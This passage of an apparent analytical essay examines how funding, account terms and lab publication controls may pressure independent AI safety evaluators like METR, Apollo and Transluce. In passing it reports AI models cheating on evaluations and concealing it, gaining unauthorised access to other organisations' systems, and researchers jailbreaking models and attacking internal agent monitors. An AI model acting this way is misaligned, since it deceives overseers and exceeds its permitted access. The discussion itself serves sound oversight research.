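The panel's first thematic brief covers the Hugging Face breach. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the brief concentrates on the agents' behaviour and on technical controls, and gives too little attention to OpenAI's responsibility as a company. This emphasis would be an agenda effect if donors had steered the panel towards it, but experts who have spent years studying misaligned AI might choose it without any donor's encouragement.

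Clearer rules would have made the dispute easier to settle. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the resolution creating the panel didn't say how the panel would set its rules of procedure. Governments left decisions about conflicts of interest on the UN's climate panel to a plenary of all member states.

### METR's rule on donations

METR does not accept gifts from lab employees, a rule it repeats to prospective donors in *Why donate?*, so it will miss the expected wave of giving by Anthropic's staff. Transformer found that Epoch AI, by contrast, accepts money from large labs, and that three other AI safety non-profits, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, had no published policy on gifts from lab employees.

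The rule has not left METR short of money. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. If METR's roughly 35 employees each cost $500,000 a year, $71 million would last about four years, although its new projects may need more staff. A group with several years' funding can risk annoying a donor. But METR's list of supporters doesn't show how much each one gives, so outsiders can't tell how much it depends on any one of them.

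The rule covers lab employees but not investors in labs. METR accepts money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends, for example. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) traces another $10 million to a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof. Gyges also acknowledges that METR seems to have mostly ended its earlier financial tie to Coefficient Giving.

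Donation rules cannot address conflicts of interest that arise from friendship. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

### Reasons to exaggerate

Donors can also reward people for making AI sound more dangerous than it is. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporters it places in major newsrooms. Its funders include Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Examiner complains that these reporters amplify the donors' worries about AI.

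This and the charge that the same donors quieten critics could both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. A donor could fund many warnings about AI in general while hoping for gentle treatment of one favoured lab. An article about the dangers of new models may contain little criticism of the company that built them, and may even make its products sound impressive.

Transformer is a counterexample. Tarbell publishes it, and Coefficient Giving is its main funder. But its article on Anthropic's wealth examined Coefficient Giving's influence on AI safety research and included an accusation that the foundation serves Anthropic's interests.

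Critics of the labs have their own reasons to overstate. Bass wrote that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", but METR takes no money from Anthropic. The chain of investments Bass describes suggests, at most, that some of METR's funders would have less to give if Anthropic failed.

Exaggeration makes criticism less informative, just as self-censorship makes praise less informative. Suppose half of all models have a serious flaw. A careful group reports a flaw in 90% of the flawed models and 10% of the sound ones, so 90% of its warnings are correct. A group whose donors want alarming results also reports a flaw in 90% of the flawed models, but in about 45% of the sound ones, so only two-thirds of its warnings are correct. A reader who can't tell the two groups apart may dismiss a correct warning.

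### What grantees have said

No grantee that has discussed its funding in these disputes reports softening a criticism of a lab. Zach Graves, president of the think tank FAI, told The Daily Signal (*AI Claims Political Neutrality—but ‘Election Safeguards’ Partners Are Flush With Left-Leaning Cash*) that FAI's work shapes its funders' thinking, not the other way round. Graves has an obvious interest in saying so, but he added that no funder provides more than 10% of FAI's revenue. FAI could survive the loss of any one donor, while Epoch AI would probably have to shrink drastically if it lost Coefficient Giving.

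The 2023 essay from Berkeley about fears of annoying a major funder comes closest to contrary testimony, but it doesn't show that anyone treated a lab leniently to please one of its investors.

The accusation in Transformer came from Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt frontier AI development. Elmore says Coefficient Giving won't fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". If she is right, the harshest critics never become grantees, so the foundation doesn't need to silence anyone. But it may decline to fund the group simply because it doubts that protest works. Comparing its rejected applicants with its grantees would help settle the question, but foundations rarely publish their rejections.

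## Independent testers who need an account with the company they test

A researcher who tests a public model without an invitation might take no money from the company that built it and have no wish to work there, but they still need an account, which the company grants on its own terms. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains how those terms work. A company's usage policy lists prohibited uses of its models, and its terms of service make that policy part of a contract, so the company can close a user's account or take legal action if they break the policy.

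Good-faith safety tests can easily break a usage policy. To find out whether a model will help someone build a weapon, a tester has to ask it for that help. Many tests also use jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safeguards. The company sees only the prompts, so it may not be able to tell a professor running a test from a terrorist.

A ban can also end work that has nothing to do with the test. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's summary of the paper, the risk of losing an account may by itself dissuade researchers who depend on it for other AI research. Scientists in other fields rely on these accounts too. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on OpenAI's free academic plan, an average of more than 270 each. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's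 use. A scientist who lost their account for testing ChatGPT's safeguards would lose a tool they use to read and write papers.

### What testers described in 2024

Longpre and 22 co-authors, many of whom had tested models themselves, compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney. All of the companies except Cohere prohibited many common safety tests in their terms. Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation of how they enforced their policies. The researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

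"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, and that Midjourney suspended the most. The paper withholds the details of most cases to keep the researchers anonymous, but it describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author who had helped to show that Midjourney's model had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and its bans on credit cards and email addresses made it harder to open new accounts. Southen published the findings anyway, so the punishment did not silence him.

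The paper's evidence of fear comes from informal discussions among the co-authors and their colleagues, not from a survey. The paper describes researchers who wait to see what happens to the first person to try a kind of test, then stay within the limits that person set. Others choose milder attacks, for example on a model's text instead of its images, or share their results only with close contacts. These accounts are a mix of first-hand and second-hand, and the paper includes no count of the people who did any of these things.

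Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample left out anyone whom the terms had deterred from safety research altogether, so it may understate the problem. But they were campaigning for new rules, and people with a grievance may have been more eager to talk to them. They note that OpenAI was often lax about enforcing its policy. They also cite about 20 papers in which outside researchers had exposed flaws in released models, so the terms had not stopped such work.

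More direct evidence of fear comes from social media research. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared Elon Musk might sue them. Nobody seems to have collected similar admissions from people who test AI models.

### The proposal for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who test a product in good faith. Longpre and colleagues proposed one against lawsuits and another against account suspensions, because a company that promised not to sue a tester could still suspend the tester's account.

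Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed its rules for reporting flaws. Researchers would have to avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Without that promise, a company could try to use two American laws against them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. OpenAI had already accused The New York Times of hacking ChatGPT while the newspaper gathered evidence for a copyright lawsuit.

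The technical safe harbour would protect accounts. Either a trusted outside body, such as a university, would approve researchers in advance, or the company would run a transparent appeals process and restore wrongly suspended accounts. Advance approval would probably reduce fear more, since a tester who relies on an appeal might spend months without an account.

In reply to the objection that criminals would claim to be researchers, Longpre and colleagues say the protection would depend on what people did, so anyone who broke the law or ignored the reporting rules would get none. This works well for lawsuits, because a court can examine the evidence afterwards, but less well for accounts, because a company has to decide quickly whether to cut off someone who appears to be designing a weapon. Longpre and colleagues accept that it is difficult to tell researchers from criminals, but think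 outside reviewers could help.

They also wanted to stop companies from being the only judges of whether a tester acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this. A tester whose findings embarrass a company has little reason to trust a promise that the company can interpret as it likes.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. Many of them presumably had accounts with the companies they were criticising, so dependence didn't keep them from objecting publicly to the rules. Signing was safer than running a forbidden test, though, because it broke no contract.

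Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) report in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that OpenAI extended its legal protection to some academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft. Anthropic later began paying for reports of jailbreaks that worked across high-risk subjects. Cohere allowed testers to stress-test and attack its models if they reported what they found, but made no explicit legal promise. As of February 2025, Klyman and colleagues knew of no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

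### The rules in 2026

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". The ban on unsolicited testing also appears in a copy from October 2025. OpenAI does not define "unsolicited safety testing", and elsewhere it allows people to use its models for research, evaluation and benchmarking. A tester who measures how often ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice can't be sure which of these rules applies.

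OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users in most of the world, also forbid bypassing "safety mitigations" and extracting the model's answers automatically. A tester with 10,000 prompts would want to automate that work. OpenAI can close an account if it decides that someone's use could cause "risk or harm to OpenAI". A nervous tester might think this covers bad publicity, though the clause is presumably meant to stop attacks and fraud.

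Users can appeal, but a user who loses the appeal and then brings a claim may recover very little. As far as the law allows, OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Under that limit, a researcher who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240, even if losing the account ended their project.

These rules are in tension with OpenAI's publication policy, which welcomes research papers about its products. They also contrast with its record on tests it has agreed to. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing", though a company can work with many outside testers and still ban everyone it hasn't chosen.

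Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking "without prior authorization from Anthropic" and contains no general exemption for good-faith safety research. It exempts security research that the system's owner has authorised, and it invites users to report harmful answers. A banned user may not open another account, and a colleague who lends them one also breaks the policy. A suspension could therefore disrupt a whole research group.

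| Company | Uninvited jailbreaking | Main exceptions | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Forbidden | Partners and uses that OpenAI approves case by case | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Forbidden | Testers with Anthropic's prior authorisation | November 2026 |
| Google | Forbidden | Legal protection for security research, but not for wider safety research | February 2025 |
| Meta | Forbidden | As for Google, but Meta alone decides what counts as good faith | February 2025 |

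It is harder to establish how often companies enforce these rules against researchers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded. It doesn't say how many of the banned users were researchers. Even if 1,000 of them had been testing its models in good faith, they would be fewer than one in 10,000 of those banned.

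The figures show that Anthropic has a working appeals process, which Longpre and colleagues could not find in 2024, but also that a tester shouldn't count on winning an appeal. Many of the failed appeals may have come from spammers, so an honest researcher's chances could be much better than 11%, but nobody outside the company can tell.

The legal risk to testers in the United States has fallen slightly. According to CyberScoop, the Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but companies can still sue. The Copyright Office concluded that section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act doesn't apply to several common ways of testing AI models, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. The office granted no exemption, so testers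 who use other methods may still face a lawsuit.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt instead of writing their own. But it protects testers only if the company whose model they test has adopted it, and that company can't authorise tests of anyone else's systems.

Europe has rules that a company can't rewrite on its own. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which covers model evaluation. According to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, the European Commission was due to start enforcing the code in August 2026.

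### Asking for permission first

A researcher who wants to stay within the rules can apply to one of the companies' own programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer free credits for safety research. Credits make a test cheaper, but a grant doesn't necessarily authorise the researcher to break the usage policy, so they would still need to ask for permission.

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues complained that these programmes often left applicants without an answer. They also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get in. If that is still true, outsiders who want permission have a reason to stay on friendly terms with the staff, and would fear losing a contact instead of an account.

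Companies also pay bounties for particular kinds of flaw. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty programme for safety problems. It pays people for showing, for example, that an attacker can hijack an AI agent and make it leak a user's data, provided the attack works at least half the time. The programme does not cover general jailbreaks, although OpenAI may pay for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear fix. One criticism, made in the forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, is that nobody outside OpenAI can see which reports it accepts or why.

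OpenAI invites selected people to test its most sensitive safeguards privately. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its protections against biological misuse. Applicants must already have a ChatGPT account, so someone who has lost theirs for testing without permission can't apply. Those OpenAI accepts must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

OpenAI has a good reason for secrecy here, because a published jailbreak could help someone make a biological weapon before OpenAI fixes the flaw. OpenAI admits in *Trusted Access for Cyber* that restrictions meant to prevent harm have "created friction for good-faith work", and it offers vetted cybersecurity researchers easier access. Vetting works better for people who want to find and fix flaws than for people who want to show that a company's safeguards don't work as advertised, because the company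 decides who may test them.

### Tests never run and results never published

The rules can suppress criticism by discouraging researchers from running a test or from sharing the result.

Researchers who believe a safeguard is weak but don't test it, for fear of losing their account, are censoring themselves even though they have no findings to withhold. A survey about withheld findings would miss them.

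A researcher who has already found a flaw could lose their account by publishing it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules forbid the test, not the paper about it, but the paper shows the company that its author broke the rules, which the company's monitoring may have missed. The researcher might delay the paper, leave out the method or tell only a few friends, as some of the researchers whom Longpre and colleagues describe did.

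In an invented example, 100 researchers consider testing a safeguard and 40 decide not to risk it. The other 60 run the test and 15 of them find a flaw, but five of those 15 don't publish, so readers see ten reports. If all 100 had run the test, found flaws at the same rate and published them, there would have been 25 reports. Ten of the 15 missing reports were lost because researchers never ran the test, and five because researchers withheld their results. A promise not to punish publication would recover at most those five.

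If 25 testers find the same flaw and fear keeps 15 of them from reporting it, the other ten reports are plenty. Fear does more damage when only a few specialists can carry out a test.

Some testers can protect themselves by posting a jailbreak under a false name. This helps academics less, because they need publications under their own names and their universities may require them to follow a company's terms.

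### The Coalition's survey

In the most recent survey of independent researchers, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026), 72% of AI researchers named developers' lack of transparency as a major barrier to their work, and 55% of all respondents said their personal safety was getting worse.

The 72% figure is evidence of ignorance rather than fear. The 55% figure is more relevant, but the Coalition describes threats from governments as well as companies, including deportation and, for small non-profits, subpoenas from AI labs. A guarantee from OpenAI that someone could keep their account would not protect them from deportation.

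The Coalition surveyed its own members, and its announcement of the results doesn't give the number of respondents or the response rate. Members who had experienced threats may have been more likely to answer. In August 2025, the International Communication Association circulated results from the Coalition's previous survey, in which nearly 70% of respondents reported safety or security threats. That figure and the later 55% don't show whether conditions improved, because the earlier question was about threats and the later one was about whether things were getting worse.

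Coalition members don't take money from large technology companies, so the survey reveals little about researchers who do. Members may still need accounts to test closed models, and could have told the Coalition whether they had avoided a test for fear of a ban, but the published findings include no figure for this. A future survey could cover how many tests each member considered, ran and published in the past year, and why they didn't run or publish the rest.

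### Models that anyone can download

Researchers don't need an account to study open-weight models, which they can download and run on their own computers. Longpre and colleagues found that most outside safety testing concentrated on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama models. Llama was popular partly because Meta couldn't end a project by closing an account. Even so, users could lose their rights under Llama 2's licence if they used the model's answers in certain copyright lawsuits.

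A downloaded model is also better for some kinds of research. The tester can examine the numbers inside it and see the probability it gives each possible next word. If the developer has released versions from before and after safety training, the tester can compare them. The model stays the same until the tester changes it, so other researchers can repeat the experiment. A company can change or withdraw a closed model halfway through a study.

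But an open-weight model can't show how well a lab protects its closed products. When ChatGPT refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model itself, from a separate filter that checks the prompt, or from the software around them. A tester who downloads a different company's model learns nothing about OpenAI's filters or how quickly OpenAI fixes a flaw. A jailbreak that works on an open model may also work on a closed one, but testers need an account with the closed model's company to find out.

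If many researchers make this choice, the developers who share the most will get the most scrutiny. A company that publishes its model's weights could then have a long list of documented flaws, while a company that bans uninvited tests could look safer because fewer people have checked its model. Readers who compare the two should first ask how many outsiders were free to test each model.

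## Evaluators whom the labs let inside

A tester with an ordinary account can examine only what a company sells. Some of the most important questions about a frontier lab concern things customers don't see, such as how its staff use unreleased models and whether its monitoring would catch one that misbehaved. Third-party evaluators can study these only if the lab lets them in, on terms the lab sets.

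Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders testing only a finished model could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might do serious damage inside a company long before release, and the danger depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model.

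Letting evaluators in can expose problems before they write anything. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of its Claude models' work, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which the models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff found a fourth in August, in a set of transcripts the search had missed, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. This discovery didn't require METR to criticise anyone, but METR did have to be on good enough terms with Anthropic to receive the transcripts.

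### Who could stop METR from publishing

METR publishes the terms of its agreements, so outsiders can see how much control each lab had. The terms differed considerably across four reports from 2026 and didn't steadily improve.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI in their own work. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public details METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which none of the companies had the right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

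However, a company could withdraw silently until it had approved the release of any of its information. If a fifth company had joined and left after reading its private report, readers would never have known. Suppose ten labs join such an exercise, five with good safeguards and five with bad ones, and three of the bad ones leave. Five of the seven labs in the public report would then have good safeguards, so the industry would look better than it is, even if the report were accurate about all seven.

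OpenAI had more control a month later, when METR evaluated its model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve what METR published. They and METR had informally agreed that the review would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and METR says it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. METR could publish anything that relied only on information that had since become public. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

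The text that OpenAI approved was not especially flattering. METR had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software, and noted that the model also concealed misbehaviour. But METR called it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour. That is reasonable, since a model that misbehaves openly may be less worrying than one that has learned to hide it. However, METR's wish to stay on good terms with OpenAI could influence this kind of judgement without anyone noticing.

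In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one section of Anthropic's August report on the risks from its models. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it entirely, but it made no redactions. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR changed some wording and improved its methodology but kept its conclusions.

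These terms were already out of date. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges). But the reviewers had started work before Anthropic announced its new arrangements, and had seen only its internal risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms for METR's later work.

The arrangement had changed by the next review, published on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive other data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could tell readers if Anthropic did so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material, and METR does not mention a veto in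 its description of the terms.

| Report | Lab's power over publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | No approval right; each lab could redact its own non-public information or withdraw silently | Labs removed some details, and METR noted only redactions it considered highly relevant |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI had to approve the text | No changes to conclusions or tone |
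| Review of Anthropic on misalignment, October | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | No redactions; minor changes |
| Review of Anthropic on automated research, November | Anthropic could redact non-public information | METR described the redactions important to its conclusions |

Under the November terms, Anthropic controls which of its secrets are published, and METR controls the judgements. The two may be hard to separate, because a judgement can reveal the fact it is based on. For example, if METR had concluded that AI had tripled the speed of Anthropic's research, Anthropic might have considered that number confidential.

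The right to disclose redactions is valuable even when an evaluator has none to disclose. If METR always reports important redactions, readers can infer that Anthropic cut nothing important when METR reports none. They can infer much less if METR lacks that right or uses it only sometimes. METR had already tested a stronger check in March, when it read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026).

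### What METR left out

In the Frontier Risk Report, METR acknowledges that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this affected the pilot. METR offered the silent exit and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

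Under the counterfactual test, these choices count as self-censorship if METR would have said more had it needed nothing further from the labs.

METR's decision not to compare the labs comes closest to self-censorship. A regulator or a business choosing a model would want to know which lab had the weakest safeguards, and METR had inside access to four of them. One good reason not to rank labs is that they may have shared different information, so a ranking could penalize the most open one. But an evaluator that needed nothing from the labs would probably have compared them at least where the evidence was similar. Others, such as the Future of Life Institute in its safety index, do rank the labs, but without the access METR had in this pilot.

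Accepting redactions is similar. The companies made the cuts, and METR decided when to object. METR says the companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it didn't tell readers about this because it didn't consider the details important enough. If METR would have pushed harder to keep those details with nothing at stake, it was holding back. The loss seems small, since the main claims stayed in, but we have only METR's judgement for that.

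The unflattering claims that METR cut are the hardest to classify, because any careful reviewer might cut a weak claim about a side issue. But METR mentions these cuts while explaining how its relationships affected its judgement, which suggests that it cut some of the claims because of those relationships.

Whether METR's cuts introduced bias depends largely on whether it also cut flattering claims that were just as weak. Suppose an evaluator has 20 flattering claims and 20 unflattering ones, and its confidence in each set is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. It publishes flattering claims if it is at least 70% confident, but unflattering ones only if it is at least 85% confident. Readers then see 12 flattering claims and six unflattering ones, although the evaluator started with equal numbers and can defend all 18 it published.

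METR says it stands by its claims and conclusions despite these considerations, and there is no particular reason to doubt that. But this assurance covers what METR published, and doesn't establish whether the claims it left out would have changed a reader's overall impression.

The silent exit is different because it is a condition of the agreement, so keeping quiet about a withdrawal would not itself be self-censorship. But METR says it offered the silent exit to maintain good relations, so its dependence helped create the rule.

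METR's admission is first-hand, which makes it better evidence than most of what people have reported about students and professors. An organisation can gain some trust by admitting to minor concessions, but few readers would have noticed if METR had said nothing.

### A harsh review that Anthropic could have blocked

The October review is the best evidence against self-censorship. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker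 than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed all of this but didn't, and it didn't shut METR out afterwards, at least not immediately. METR published the better-informed November review 16 days later. In it, METR again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. METR also gave Anthropic's critics some of their best material, even though it depended on the lab's permission. Its companion report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work prompted concern in the field and calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

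METR's assurance that its conclusions survived Anthropic's review is less informative than it seems, because it covers only the period after METR sent a draft. Authors who censor themselves do it earlier, while deciding what to write. A lab has no reason to ask for changes to a draft that already avoids everything it would object to. METR's draft was harsh enough that self-censorship probably doesn't fully explain why the conclusions survived, though the draft might have been harsher without it.

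METR criticized Anthropic's evidence and methods, which the company can try to improve. It did not argue that Anthropic should stop building more capable models, and its task of reviewing a risk report didn't call for that argument. The review therefore can't show how an evaluator would fare if it told a lab that its whole strategy was wrong.

A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood employees later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. A company that hopes to catch misbehaving models will usually be glad to learn about such vulnerabilities, so these findings reveal little about its tolerance for criticism. Testifying to politicians is riskier. METR reports that its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate in September about the Hugging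 Face breach. OpenAI still included METR in the embedded programme it announced in November.

A matched comparison would be more convincing than any of these cases, and METR's record almost provides one. METR lists 15 evaluation reports on AI models, 12 done in partnership with developers and three with no company involvement. According to METR, those three all cover Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. A difference in tone between the two groups could reflect the models' abilities or the lack of inside information as easily as METR's need for access. A more useful test would be for two METR teams to evaluate the same American model after its release, one working with the company and the other without its involvement, and for METR to publish both reports.

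### Free tokens, salaries and job offers

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others give METR free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A lab that was angry with METR could stop providing them.

Free tokens probably give the labs less power over METR than control over access does. METR is well funded, so it could buy tokens for public models at the ordinary price and do somewhat less work. It can't buy access to an unreleased model or a lab's internal records, because no lab sells them to the public. METR could help readers judge the free tokens by publishing their approximate value from each company every year, since readers would react differently to $50,000 from one lab than to $5 million.

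Evaluators' staff may have their own reasons to be polite to the labs, which hire people with the same skills. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs, which should make moving to a lab less tempting, although lab employees can also receive valuable shares. The temptation may grow as more evaluators work inside labs, because someone who spends months alongside a company's researchers and impresses them is in much the same position as a fellow with a mentor from the company.

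A ban on such moves would make it harder for evaluators to recruit people who have worked at a lab and know how it trains models and where problems tend to go unnoticed, because those people could not later return. A cooling-off period is a compromise that requires people to wait a set time after leaving one side before working for or evaluating the other. It works best against people who have a particular job in view, since a six-month wait would hardly affect an evaluator who hopes to join a lab in three years.

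### OpenAI's four pilots

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Amodei in promising independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants. OpenAI's protocols for the programme include conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods, a way to resolve disputes and periods of responsible disclosure before publication.

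In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix what they find before they publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company broke its own rules, because it can't patch that.

Transluce, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI models, has described its terms in the most detail. Its staff were to work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, checking how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They take no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI also approves the staff and can screen them for security and conflicts of interest. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot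 with OpenAI* that it keeps editorial control, subject to two restrictions.

One condition allows OpenAI to see the report before release and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The other condition forbids Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce will have access to at least one. This is a serious limit, because unreleased models are among the main reasons to send evaluators inside. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceptive and a released one was not, it could publish only the finding about the released model.

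The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company would learn about the internal model. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. Transluce has promised to report which requests for more access OpenAI approved and which it declined.

Apollo Research has sent a larger team, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months, and will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI refuses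 to confirm something.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. This right helps evaluators who are reluctant to accuse a lab of hiding something. They can write, for example, "OpenAI declined to confirm two statements", which takes less courage than guessing at the reason, and readers can draw their own conclusions.

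OpenAI plans for METR to carry out two assessments. In the first, METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding success. METR would set its own priorities for this assessment within the agreed access. The second would test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will publish some findings from the pilot, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values independence. But if a lab might one day buy an evaluator, the evaluator's owners could gain much more from the lab's goodwill than any single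 job applicant could.

Critics say the programme falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to tell the evaluators something in confidence would have to tell the company too.

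OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI let credible groups in at all, since nobody forced it to, but agrees that the terms don't meet Altman's promise.

The assessors themselves have been more restrained. On 29 September, Apollo Research wrote that meaningful external testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later it was "excited to announce" a pilot with "scoped rules of access". It made clear that the pilot was only a step towards embedded evaluation, and Transluce said that its own access was not comparable to an employee's. Both groups disclosed the gap but left it to people outside the programme to call it a broken promise. That might be self-censorship, but it might also be tact at the start of a negotiation,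 or a sincere belief that limited access is far better than none.

### The three dismissed researchers

Evaluators inside a lab also depend on employees who will tell them where to look. In the autumn of 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how safe this was for employees.

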